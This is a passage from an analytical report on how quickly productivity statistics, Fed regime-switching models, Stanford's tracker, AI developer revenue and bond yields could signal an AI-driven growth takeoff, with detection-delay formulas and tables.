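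Jones and Tonetti fit their model to American data. If future automation resembles the past, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. In both cases growth accelerates as automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation.

Critics think the model automates tasks too slowly. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario, mainly because more general AI would automate the remaining tasks sooner. Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces much of the disagreement about AI and growth to the bottlenecks these tasks create. Past automation used specialised machines, so it is weak evidence about how long tasks would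 remain bottlenecks once a single AI system could learn nearly all of them. It is better evidence about the years before that, when a warning would be most useful.

Bottlenecks that limit output do not limit harm in the same way, because damaging one link can break the whole chain, as Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. An AI that is superhuman only at software engineering might raise output very little, yet allow someone to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory. Weak links could therefore lengthen L while the time to decisive capability stays short.

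Christiano draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same feature of the economy. If people and AI complement each other, their joint output exceeds the sum of what each could produce alone, so weak AI starts to help earlier. Both conclusions can be true, because complementarity brings forward a small rise in output and delays the large one. The small rise is harder to tell from noise.

### Quality that statistics miss

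Some of AI's benefits never appear in output figures. If AI helps an accountant give better advice for the same fee, measured output may stay the same. If a free chatbot answers a question that someone would have paid the accountant to answer, measured output falls. Statisticians adjust for quality in goods such as computers, where they can compare speed and memory, but they have no equally good way to do this for advice, teaching or care. These gaps mainly make the measured shift in growth smaller rather than later, and a smaller shift would take longer to detect.

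### Could AI automate ordinary work first?

If AI can do ordinary jobs before it can do AI research, the economy will change before takeoff begins. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for this in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025).

Part of Erdil and Barnett's case is that a developer looking for revenue would try to automate ordinary work. American labour productivity grew by about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022, and they estimate that research and development accounted for only about 0.4 percentage points of that. The United States also spends roughly 20 times as much on labour in general as on research labour.

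Erdil and Barnett also examined 14 tasks that medical scientists perform and judged that only six required only abstract reasoning. The others involved handling samples, using equipment or directing long studies. They argue that an AI able to do all of this work could also do most other jobs, and would probably have automated many routine ones already. They expect several waves of disruptive automation, visible to nearly everyone, before AI causes explosive growth.

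However, medical research is a poor guide to AI research, which people do almost entirely on computers. The reply *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* gives further reasons why AI research might be automated early:

- AI researchers earn very high salaries, so replacing them could pay even while AI is expensive to run.
- Research depends on the best ideas and tolerates many failed ones, whereas surgery requires consistent reliability.
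- Few regulations require a person to do AI research.
- AI companies understand the work and hold detailed records of how their own staff do it.

It also argues that automating research on AI, chips and weapons could matter more for national power than automating work that contributes more to output. Companies and governments may want an advantage over rivals more than immediate revenue, so a task's economic value is a weak guide to when AI will automate it.

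METR's findings at Anthropic at least partly support the view that AI will automate research before other work, since AI progress there sped up while American productivity grew at its usual rate. Erdil and Barnett could reply that full automation of research is still some way off and that automation of other work may catch up before then. Their argument is stronger for research that needs laboratories, and for the stage when AI research runs short of chips, than for the step to an Automated Coder.

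### From code to finished software

Software is a good place to look for the gap between using AI and producing more, because programmers adopted AI early and left detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when AI tools were less widely used.

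The tools ranged from programs that complete a line of code to agents that carry out a task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting them.

| Activity | Level relative to no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
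| Releases of finished software | 1.3 times |

The effect shrinks at nearly every stage because people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort. The formula above implies that if writing code made up half the cost of a release, unlimited free code would raise the number of releases by only 26%.

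They also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software. The number of new apps had risen overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. Either the additional apps were not very good or users needed more time to find them, and the data could not show which.

The study measures how much of the effect is lost, not how long it takes to arrive, so some of the missing output may come later. The loss may also shrink as AI takes over more of the process, since autocomplete alone raised releases by only about 10%. The comparison is observational, so developers who adopted AI may have been about to do more work anyway, although the researchers found no sign of this in the weeks before adoption. They also could not observe most of the software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit may lie.

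Even a large effect on the software industry would have only a small effect on the whole economy. If an industry makes up 2% of output and produces 30% more, GDP rises by a one-time 0.6%. Spread over three years, that adds 0.2 percentage points to annual growth.

### From industries to the whole economy

Industry data show a similar gap. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City bulletin, compares the years before the pandemic with late 2022 to mid-2025. Summed across industries, annual productivity growth rose from 1.2% to about 2.5%, but a small group of industries produced most of the gain. The weakest contributors, which together made up about 64% of the economy, made no net contribution.

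In industries where the share of firms using AI was ten percentage points higher, productivity grew about two percentage points faster per year. Differences in adoption accounted for 19% of the variation in productivity growth between industries, but less than 3% of the variation in how much each industry added to the pickup in national productivity growth. Manufacturing's contribution rose more than the information industry's, although manufacturers reported using less AI.

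Syverson compared industries over a longer period and also found a positive relationship, but it was weak enough that it could be due to chance. Leaving out retail, where productivity rose sharply despite little use of AI, made the relationship more than twice as strong, but he warns against relying heavily on a result that depends on dropping one industry. He also notes that productivity began to accelerate in 2022, when AI investment was still small, so AI probably did not start the acceleration by itself.

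These findings could mean that AI is already adding a few tenths of a percentage point to growth, or that productive industries have more money to try AI and are more willing to do so. If the first explanation is right, L is already negative for a very small growth shift, but a shift large enough to notice may still be years away. Any value of L should therefore be given with the size of the shift it refers to.

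### The range of deployment lags

The table converts these views into rough values of L, measured from the arrival of an Automated Coder to a growth shift of about one percentage point. None of the forecasters uses exactly these milestones, so the conversions need further assumptions.

| View | Approximate L | Assumption behind the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates ordinary work first | −10 to −3 years | Waves of automation last several years before AI takes over research |
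| AI output triples every year | −3 to −1 years | The Automated Coder arrives one to three years before output first doubles within a year |
| AI research comes first, then rapid adoption | +0.5 to +2 years | Firms adopt AI widely after 3 to 12 months of rapid progress inside AI companies |
| A J-curve like those of earlier technologies | +5 to +10 years | Understatement began in 2022 and lasts 10 to 15 years, and the Automated Coder arrives in 2027 |
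| Weak links, with automation as in the past | Several decades | Growth is still only 2.5% a year in 2075 |
| Growth stays on trend until AI takes over | No shift in time | Regulation and slow adoption hold until AI can bypass them |

The Full Takeoff Model and GATE also give negative lags, because firms in those models use AI almost as soon as it is profitable. Evidence from software and from industries makes such quick adoption hard to believe. The longest lags are based on technologies that could not help firms adopt them. A range of −3 to +5 years excludes the extreme views and is reasonable to use, though the evidence does not point to a particular value within it.

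L is also linked to the takeoff duration T. If scarce chips, slow experiments or AI's inability to do messy work hold back the economy, they may also hold back AI research, which would lengthen both L and T and change the warning margin less. Regulation of medicine or construction, slow reorganisation in ordinary firms and secrecy inside AI companies delay growth without slowing AI research much, so they shorten the warning margin by almost the full length of the delay.

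## How many quarters of data does it take to recognise a change in growth?

The recognition delay D begins when AI starts to change growth. Its length depends mainly on how large the change is compared with the usual fluctuations in the data. American labour productivity is the best-studied case, because economists have tried for decades to spot changes in its trend and have checked how long it took them.

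### How noisy productivity growth is

*Tracking Productivity in Real Time* (Kahn and Rich, Federal Reserve Bank of New York, 2006) reports that annualised quarterly productivity growth had averaged 2.3% since 1947, with a standard deviation of nearly 4 percentage points. Growth was above 5% or below zero in 43% of quarters, so a single unusually high or low figure is little evidence that the underlying growth rate has changed.

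The data later became less volatile. *Tracking the New Economy* (2003), an earlier draft of Kahn and Rich's research, reports a standard deviation of 4.2 points for 1948 to 1973, 3.0 for 1974 to 1995 and 2.5 for 1996 to 2002. The standard deviation for the five quarters up to the third quarter of 2026 is about 1.8, but five figures are too few to establish much. The pandemic caused such extreme swings that the Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) fits its model only to data through 2019. A standard deviation of 2.5 to 4 points is reasonable for the calculations that follow.

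Averaging over several quarters reduces the noise, but slowly. If quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, the standard deviation is 2 points for a one-year average and 1 point for a four-year average. By comparison, the slow and fast periods of American productivity growth since the Second World War differed by only about 1.7 points.

### Detecting a sudden rise

Suppose growth has averaged 2% and analysts want to know whether it has risen to 7%. Each quarter they subtract the midpoint, 4.5%, from the latest growth rate and add the result to a running total. If the total falls below zero, they reset it to zero. While growth averages 2%, a typical quarter lowers the total by 2.5 points, so the resets keep it near zero. Once growth averages 7%, a typical quarter raises the total by 2.5 points. The analysts report a change when the total exceeds a threshold they chose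 in advance.

This is the cumulative sum (CUSUM) test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in *Continuous Inspection Schemes* (1954) to check the quality of factory output. Gary Lorden proved in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution* (1971) that when false alarms are very rare, essentially no other rule has a shorter worst-case delay in detecting a change.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, δ the rise in growth and γ the average number of quarters between false alarms. A line at σ² × ln(γ) ÷ δ keeps false alarms at least γ quarters apart on average. After the change, the total climbs by δ/2 a quarter, so

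delay in quarters ≈ 2 × σ² × ln(γ) ÷ δ²

If the noise is 4 points and analysts accept one false alarm every 20 years (80 quarters), the alarm threshold for a five-point rise in growth is 14 points. The running total climbs 2.5 points a quarter after such a rise, so it takes 5.6 quarters to reach the threshold. A rise twice as large takes one-fourth as long to detect. Cutting false alarms to one every 200 years lengthens the delay by only about 50%.

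For small rises, however, this formula gives delays that are much too long. With a 1.7-point rise, a line at that height would produce a false alarm only about once in 350 years, so analysts who accept one in 20 years can lower it. David Siegmund's *Sequential Analysis* (1985) gives a better approximation. It first finds the value h for which

exp(h) − h − 1 = γ × δ² ÷ (2σ²)

and then gives

delay in quarters ≈ (h − 1 + exp(−h)) × 2σ² ÷ δ²

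The table compares the two, with one false alarm in 80 quarters throughout.

| Lasting rise in annual growth | Simple formula, noise of 4 points | Siegmund's approximation, noise of 4 points | Siegmund's approximation, noise of 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 140 quarters | 27 quarters | 17 quarters |
| 1.7 points | 48 quarters | 16 quarters | 9 quarters |
| 3 points | 16 quarters | 8 quarters | 4 quarters |
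| 5 points | 5.6 quarters | 4.1 quarters | 2.1 quarters |
| 10 points | 1.4 quarters | 1.5 quarters | 1 quarter |

These figures are illustrations based on the assumptions that growth jumps overnight, that the noise in one quarter is unrelated to the noise in the next, and that nobody revises the data. They also depend on analysts already knowing the old growth rate, the amount of noise and the size of the rise they are looking for. Real analysts know none of these exactly, and productivity also rises and falls with the business cycle, so most real delays would be longer.

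A one-point rise is realistic. According to Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment* (2026), economists in one survey expected annual productivity growth of 2%, 3% or 4% by 2050, depending on whether AI progress up to 2030 was slow, moderate or rapid. By Siegmund's approximation, telling neighbouring scenarios apart would take four to seven years of data, even if growth had already settled at its new rate.

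### Detecting a gradual rise

AI would probably raise growth over several quarters or years instead of overnight. The same reasoning applies to a gradual rise if we count how much evidence each quarter adds. If growth instead rises by δ at once and stays there, with noise σ, each quarter adds δ²/(2σ²) units of evidence on average, and an alarm requires ln(γ) units. For a 5-point rise and noise of 4 points, each quarter adds 0.78 units and the alarm requires 4.4, which again gives 5.6 quarters.

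Now let the shift grow by s points every quarter, so that after t quarters it equals s × t. That quarter supplies (s × t)²/(2σ²) units. The total after D quarters is roughly s² × D³ ÷ (6σ²). Setting this equal to ln(γ) gives

D ≈ cube root of (6 × σ² × ln(γ) ÷ s²)

| Increase in annual growth each quarter | Delay, noise of 4 points | Delay, noise of 2.5 points | Size of the shift at detection, noise of 4 points |
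|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 points | 18.9 quarters | 13.8 quarters | 4.7 points |
| 0.5 points | 11.9 quarters | 8.7 quarters | 5.9 points |
| 1 point | 7.5 quarters | 5.5 quarters | 7.5 points |
| 2 points | 4.7 quarters | 3.5 quarters | 9.4 points |

If growth rises by one point a quarter, the first three quarters together supply only about a tenth of the evidence needed to recognise the change. Like the simple version, the formula tends to overestimate the delay, but by less, because the shift is already large when the alarm comes.

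The median simulation of Davidson's Full Takeoff Model suggests which rows of the table are relevant. Between ten and five years before AI could automate all cognitive tasks, annual growth in world output rises by about 0.25 percentage points each quarter. Over the next three years, it rises by about two points each quarter. Faster growth is therefore easier to recognise later in such a takeoff, when less time remains.

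Doubling the pace of a gradual rise in growth shortens the detection delay, D, by 37%, whereas doubling the size of a sudden rise shortens it by about 75% under the simple formula. Even a very steep climb in growth takes about a year of data to confirm.

### Adding wages and consumption

Kahn and Rich shorten the delay by using more than productivity data. In standard growth theory, technical progress raises output per hour, real pay per hour, and consumer spending divided by hours worked at the same rate in the long run. Each series has some noise of its own, so a rise in all three is better evidence than a rise in one. Their model treats each series as a sum:

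series = shared trend + business cycle + its own noise

In the model, the trend shared by the data series grows at either about 1.3% or about 2.9% a year, and can switch between these rates in any quarter. Economists call this a regime-switching model, a regime being a long period of fast or slow growth. The model uses all the data so far to calculate the probability that the economy is now in the fast-growth regime. Data on hours worked help to separate the trend from the business cycle, because productivity tends to fall in recessions and rise sharply when a recovery begins.

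The model estimates when growth switches between fast and slow periods and how often this happens, so nobody has to choose the dates beforehand. In an October 2003 draft, Kahn and Rich found that fast periods last about 25 years on average and slow ones about 18. Because switches are so rare, it takes a lot of evidence to make one probable.

With figures up to mid-2002, a version of the model that used only productivity and hours gave about a 50% probability of fast growth, even though growth had picked up roughly five years earlier. The extra data in the full model raised this to 97%. Over the whole period, adding pay alone brought the results closer to the full model's than adding consumption alone, but in the most recent years adding consumption brought them closer.

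This method could work less well for AI than it did for computers. It relies on workers' share of national income staying roughly constant, so that pay follows productivity. If AI replaces workers and most of the gains go to the owners of machines, productivity could accelerate while pay stagnates, and the pay data would be misleading evidence against the acceleration. Consumption might also lag if the owners reinvested most of their gains.

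The model also has only two growth rates, the faster of which is about 3% a year. If productivity began growing by 10% a year, the estimated probability of the fast state would soon approach 100%. Analysts could tell from this that growth had risen, but not that the rise was unprecedented.

### How the model would have done in 1997 and 2005

Kahn and Rich ran the model on the data as they stood each August, before later revisions. In hindsight, the computer-era boom began at about the beginning of 1997. By August 1998, with six quarters of data from the boom, the probability of fast growth had clearly risen. By August 1999, with ten quarters, it was almost the same as the probability calculated with hindsight.

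The Cleveland Fed reports a similar result for the slowdown that followed the first quarter of 2005. The probability of fast growth had clearly fallen by August 2006, after five quarters, and was close to its final value by August 2007, after nine. Kahn, Rich and their co-authors conclude that both changes were recognised within about two years.

The model's signal changed between the August snapshots. From mid-2005, weak pay growth led it to indicate a possible return to slow growth, but the warning disappeared after the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised pay upwards. In November 2006, Kahn and Rich wrote that the underlying trend remained strong. By the Cleveland Fed's later dating, the trend had already weakened in 2005, so economists had abandoned a correct warning for a while because of better data.

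The January 2003 draft put the delay in recognising the 1990s boom at two years, and the October 2003 draft put it at one quarter. In the October draft, the probability passed 50% in the second quarter of 1998 with hindsight, and in the third quarter using only earlier quarters. The one-quarter gap is therefore the advantage of hindsight, not the time since growth rose. The same draft dates the acceleration in productivity to the third quarter of 1997, and the probability first exceeded 90% a year and a half later, with data for the first quarter of 1999.

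Both drafts also made the test too easy. They used revised figures that nobody had at the time, and they fitted the model to the whole period, including the boom it was supposed to detect.

Quick detection also leads to false alarms. The January draft lists three occasions when the model indicated a return to fast growth that did not happen.

| Year | Probability of fast growth at the time | Probability with hindsight |
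|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 72% | 10% |
| 1986 | 82% | 8% |
| 1992 | 67% | 5% |

Three false alarms in about 24 years of slow growth is one every eight years, far more often than the one in 20 years that the CUSUM figures allow. None of them reached 90%, so an analyst who waited for that level would have avoided all three. Kahn and Rich suggest that a version fitted only to the data available at the time would have given weaker false alarms, because those data would not have included the return of fast growth in the 1990s.

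A D of six to ten quarters is therefore reasonable for a shift of about 1.7 points, if analysts use a good model and act on its results. Siegmund's approximation gives a similar figure, nine quarters, for the same shift when the noise is 2.5 points. The agreement is partly luck, because Kahn and Rich needed three series, while the formula uses one and assumes perfect knowledge of its past.

### Without such a model

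Economists have taken longer to recognise changes in growth. They did not recognise the 1973 slowdown for many years, and governments that still expected fast growth set interest rates too low, which contributed to the inflation of the 1970s. In the late 1990s, economists were still arguing about whether the boom was temporary when Kahn and Rich's model would already have identified it as lasting.

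Money and Banking gives more recent evidence from the output gap, the difference between what an economy produces and what it could produce without raising inflation. Across 111 quarters, economists later revised their first estimates by an average of 1.2 percentage points. In 21 of those quarters, the revision changed the gap from positive to negative or the reverse.

Those errors also persisted, with every first estimate from 2002 to 2014 too pessimistic, by an average of 1.5 points. Statistical methods adjust fairly well to a one-time gain in output, but can take years to adjust to a change in its growth rate. They are also least reliable for the latest quarters, which matter most for a warning.

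Recognising that growth has changed is easier than estimating its new trend. Economists could detect a large shift within a year and still disagree for years about the new growth rate. A government might be willing to act once it knows that growth has changed, but a response that depends on how fast the economy will grow would have to wait longer.

### Publication and revisions

The publication lag P is short by comparison, and revisions matter more. GDP figures come out about a month after the quarter ends, and Newsroom America reported third-quarter productivity on 5 November 2026, 36 days after the quarter ended. Newsroom America gave second-quarter productivity growth as 1.4% in both August and September, but a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026) gave it as 2.1% by November. The higher figure also fits the official yearly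 growth rate better. This change of 0.7 percentage points within three months is almost half the difference between the fast and slow regimes.

### What the models show about the economy now

Several regional banks of the US Federal Reserve have used regime-switching models to ask whether fast growth has returned. The Cleveland Fed used Kahn and Rich's method, as did staff at the St. Louis Fed, whose president, Musalem (2026), cited their estimate in *How Should the Promise of Higher Productivity Growth Change the Reality of Monetary Policy Today?* The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) applied a related model separately to labour productivity and total factor productivity (TFP).

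| Estimate | Latest data | Evidence used | Probability of fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland Fed | 2024, third quarter | Productivity, pay and consumption | 41% |
| San Francisco Fed | 2025, fourth quarter | Labour productivity | 57% |
| San Francisco Fed | 2025, fourth quarter | TFP | 21% |
| St. Louis Fed | 2026, first quarter | Kahn and Rich's approach | 25% |

None of these estimates is close to a convincing warning. For the same quarter, one San Francisco estimate is nearly three times the other because they use different data. A probability from one model is therefore weak evidence, and agreement between the models would be stronger evidence.

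The Cleveland Fed's 41% came more from revised data than from new growth. Productivity growth had averaged 3.6% in the last three quarters of 2023, yet the model still indicated slow growth when it used the data available in August 2024. In September, statisticians revised their figures from 2018 onward. The revision raised annual productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points, growth in consumption per hour by 0.28 points and growth in hourly pay by 0.35 points. With the revised data, the model's probability of fast growth was higher for the whole period since early 2023.

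The gap between the San Francisco Fed's two figures comes from investment, which can raise labour productivity without raising TFP. The bank's economists think AI investment may so far have given workers better tools without making the economy much more efficient.

They also note that the same gap appeared in the 1990s. When they cut off the data at the end of 1997, both probabilities were rising, and the one based on labour productivity was higher, but fast growth was not certain on either measure. Today's mixed readings are therefore consistent with the early part of a boom, but also with a temporary improvement, so the comparison with the 1990s does not help much in telling the two apart.

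Later figures have not settled whether the economy is in a fast or a slow regime of productivity growth. In the third quarter of 2026, GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% by the first estimate, and productivity at 3.6%. Over the latest four quarters, however, productivity grew by 2.1%. That is close to 2.15%, the midpoint between the 1.3% and 3.0% regimes in the Cleveland Fed's model, so those quarters would leave the running total of a CUSUM test between the two rates almost unchanged. They are, however, evidence against a very large shift.

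Some economists have read the data more optimistically. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Erik Brynjolfsson, director of the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, estimated productivity growth of about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He thought the United States was entering the rising part of the productivity J-curve, where earlier investment in AI begins to raise productivity, but said that several more periods of strong growth would be needed to confirm it. Yearly productivity growth was lower by the third quarter of 2026, so his view has not been confirmed.

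A July 2026 note from the Federal Reserve found only limited signs of a broad transformation in output and jobs, with the real effects of AI concentrated in certain parts of the economy. GDP is especially hard to interpret during the boom in data centres. Money and Banking estimates that AI-related investment was contributing about one percentage point to GDP growth by early 2026, just below the peak contribution from similar investment in 1999. A one-point rise in GDP growth might therefore reflect spending on AI rather than what AI produces.

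Productivity growth is a better measure for this purpose, but Money and Banking, like Syverson, finds that its recent improvement began before the AI investment boom. A regime-switching model could therefore detect a real change in growth that had little to do with AI.

### Stanford's Takeoff Tracker

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab looks for a much larger change than a return to the growth of the 1990s. Its Takeoff Tracker, since renamed the Transformation Tracker, follows 12 indicators that should rise if AI were causing explosive growth. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) describes them:

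- growth in output, labour productivity and TFP
- the real interest rate
- the share of national income that goes to capital instead of labour
- two measures of how much of the price of goods goes to capital along the whole supply chain, which would reach 100% if machines could make more machines without any human labour
- three measures of how much of the capital stock consists of computing equipment, software and research
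- growth in energy use and in electricity generation

For each indicator, the lab fits a trend to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997. It then simulates many possible histories for the years since, with random variation like that of the past but the trend held flat at its 2010 level. Finally, it compares the indicator's average over the latest year with the same average in the simulations. A result higher than 95% of the simulations counts as strong evidence of transformation, and one between the 80th and 95th percentiles counts as mild evidence. A result in the bottom 20% counts as evidence against, and anything else is neutral.

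The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) lists seven indicators as neutral, three as mild and two as strong for May 2026. By 1 July the real interest rate had moved from neutral to mild, leaving six neutral, four mild and two strong. The lab saw no decisive evidence of transformation on either date.

If nothing had changed and the indicators were independent, on average about 0.6 of the 12 would appear strong by chance, 1.8 mild and 2.4 contradictory. In fact, two were strong, four were mild and none were contradictory. But both strong indicators, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in the capital stock, were already rising before modern AI. Because the simulations hold the trend flat from 2010, an indicator can reach the strong category by continuing to rise as it did before. The lab chose this so that lasting trends would count as evidence.

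The rise in capital's share is consistent with AI replacing labour, but it is not evidence of a recent break. A change of this kind would also make Kahn and Rich's pay data less useful. The three growth indicators, which are most directly relevant to D, were all neutral.

One-year averages reduce false alarms but slow the tracker down, since a sudden rise in growth takes four quarters to have its full effect on the average. If quarterly growth has independent noise of 2.5 to 4 points, the 95th percentile for a one-year average would be about 2 to 3.3 points above normal. A five-point rise in growth would then typically reach the strong category after two or three quarters. A lasting rise of 1.7 points would typically reach only the mild category, and would reach the strong one only if chance pushed growth higher.

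## Could revenue, interest rates or jobs data give an earlier warning?

Productivity figures are slow to give a warning mainly because they are noisy. Statisticians already publish them about five weeks after the quarter ends, so a series that came out sooner would save little time unless it also moved earlier or fluctuated less. AI developers' revenue, real interest rates and employment in the jobs most exposed to automation might do so, but none of them measures output, and each moves for reasons unrelated to takeoff.

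### Revenue as a measure of capability

The AI Futures Model can use revenue to forecast when an Automated Coder (AC) will arrive. It fits a curve to the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer and to AI's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. So far revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the index:

future revenue = present revenue × 10^(points gained ÷ 15)

Each forecaster then guesses how much revenue the leading developer would have when it had just built an AC. The model calculates how many points AI must gain before revenue reaches that level, and how long this would take given the growth of data centres and AI's help with research.

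Suppose the guess is $1 trillion a year, a figure chosen only for illustration. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, or $68 billion annualised, so it would have to grow about 15-fold. That corresponds to 17.5 points, which would take 14 months at 15 points a year, the forecasters' estimate of the present pace. If the guess were $3 trillion, it would take 20 months. A tenfold error in the guess moves the date by only a year, so the method can be useful although nobody knows the right level.

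The result is more sensitive to a slowdown in revenue growth. Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but in August the forecasters' median was fivefold to sevenfold growth a year. At fivefold growth, reaching $1 trillion takes 20 months instead of 14.

The latest accounts fit that expectation. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. Quarter-on-quarter growth fell from about 144% to 47%. Four quarters at 47% would multiply revenue by 4.7, just below the forecasters' range. But price cuts and discounts took about $600 million off the third-quarter figure. Adding that back raises the annual multiple to 5.3, inside the range, though lower prices probably also attracted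 some of the extra use.

Revenue can be known quickly. Wheatley (2026), in *Ahead of IPO, Anthropic reveals its revenue grew 45% sequentially to $16.8B*, reported Anthropic's third-quarter revenue on 14 October, two weeks after the quarter ended, and the figure in the 2 November filing differed by only about 1%. But Anthropic was preparing to go public. A private company has no general duty to publish its revenue, so one that wanted to conceal its progress could withhold it.

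### Why GDP barely registers it

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year but is still tiny compared with the US economy. The table uses a rounded US GDP of $32 trillion a year throughout.

| Period | Annualised revenue | Equivalent share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | $5.6 billion | 0.02% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $68 billion | 0.2% |
| Third quarter of 2027, if growth stays at 47% a quarter | about $320 billion | 1.0% |

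Even if every dollar of the past year's increase had been new American output, it would have added only 0.2 percentage points to growth. Another year at the present pace would add about 0.8 points, still less than the one-point rise that takes years to detect in productivity data.

The true contribution to GDP could be smaller, because GDP counts only the value that each business adds. If a law firm spends $100 on AI but does no more work than before, its extra $100 of costs offsets the developer's $100 of sales, and GDP does not change. The contribution could also be larger, since many customers presumably get more from AI than they pay for it. Revenue therefore reflects what customers expect AI to be worth to them, some time before productivity data show whether they were right.

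### What revenue would miss

A developer earns nothing from an AI that it uses only for its own research. Revenue could even fall during a takeoff. Suppose a company uses half of its chips to serve customers and half for research. If AIs become so productive at research that the company moves half of the chips serving customers to research, research gets 50% more computing power. The company also loses up to half its sales, which would make it look to an outsider like a business in trouble.

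Chip supply already affects the figures. Anthropic bought so much expensive short-term computing power in the third quarter that it made an operating loss. Under those conditions, revenue growth depends partly on how quickly a company can get chips and what share of them it uses to serve customers. The forecasters' curve includes neither factor. One company can also grow by taking customers from another, so the combined revenue of all the leading developers would be a better measure.

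The recent quarters show that revenue growth can mislead over short periods. Growth of 144% in one quarter would multiply revenue 35-fold in a year. An analyst who took that as the start of a takeoff would have had to withdraw the alarm three months later, when the annual pace dropped to 4.7-fold. During the same months, according to METR, research inside the company was going about twice as fast as before. Revenue growth therefore slowed while research sped up, over the short period that matters for a warning.

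### The argument from interest rates

Financial markets react within minutes, and investors can act on expected growth before it happens. In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that anyone who expects transformative AI soon should expect high real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People who expect AI to make them much richer have less reason to save now, and some will borrow against their future income, while people who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save. In both cases people lend less, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates.

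In the standard theory the real rate is roughly a sum:

real interest rate ≈ impatience + γ × expected growth of consumption + annual chance of extinction − an allowance for uncertainty

γ measures how quickly an extra dollar becomes less valuable to people as they get richer. With γ at 2, a common choice, a rise in expected growth from 2% to 10% a year adds 16 percentage points to the interest rate. The last term is negative because people who are unsure of their future income save more, which lowers the rate.

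Investors are unlikely to be certain of such an outcome, which greatly weakens the signal. If a lender thinks there is a probability p that, before a bond matures, everyone will be either dead or so rich that repayment hardly matters, the bond is worth something to the lender only in the remaining cases. Its annual yield must therefore rise by about −ln(1 − p) divided by its length in years.

| Chance of an extreme outcome before the bond matures | Added yield, 10-year bond | Added yield, 30-year bond |
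|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |

Government deficits or a change in central bank policy can also move yields by a percentage point, so it would be hard to tell from yields whether investors saw a 10% chance of transformative AI within ten years or were ignoring the possibility. The effect on yields would be clear if investors put the chance at 50%.

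Because real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low at the time, Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was probably decades away or markets were badly underestimating it. Their later paper, *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), uses inflation-linked bonds and survey data to support the link between growth and interest rates. Across countries, medium-term real rates are higher where people expect faster growth and where growth turns out faster. Earlier studies had found a weak or negative relationship, but many used short-term rates or adjusted for inflation differently.

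### Objections, and a result with the wrong sign

The theory treats growth as more of the same consumption. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can take different forms, so its effect on interest rates is unclear. If AI only made today's goods abundant, an extra dollar would be worth less to people later, so they would have less reason to save, which would push rates up. But if AI produced a treatment that added decades to people's lives, many would save more to afford it, and rates could fall.

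Some critics object to the extinction half of the argument because savings matter only in futures where the saver survives. They think people would plan for those futures, however unlikely. A low interest rate may also be an average, with investors giving some chance to an AI boom and some to long stagnation.

The most direct evidence comes from *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), which examined US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If the theory were right and investors were paying attention, yields should have risen. The falls clustered around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI to arrive sooner.

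Andrews and Farboodi compared these dates with other dates in the same year, and with central bank meetings, Treasury auctions and technology conferences. They also checked that the result didn't depend on just two or three releases. Chance therefore doesn't easily explain it, although 30 dates is a small sample. In the simplest version of the theory, with γ at 2, the average release lowered either investors' expectations of consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or their estimate of the annual chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for investors to draw either conclusion from news of faster AI progress.

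Other explanations keep the optimism and change the theory:

- AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, so that the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to consume less even though the economy grows faster.
- The gains may go to wealthy households that save most of their income and want somewhere safe to put it.
- Faster growth would improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. In *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, which Howard Kung and James Paron helped to write, falling yields need not mean that investors expect less growth.

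A follow-up, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Whether yields rise or fall therefore seems to depend on who investors think will profit, as well as on how capable AI becomes.

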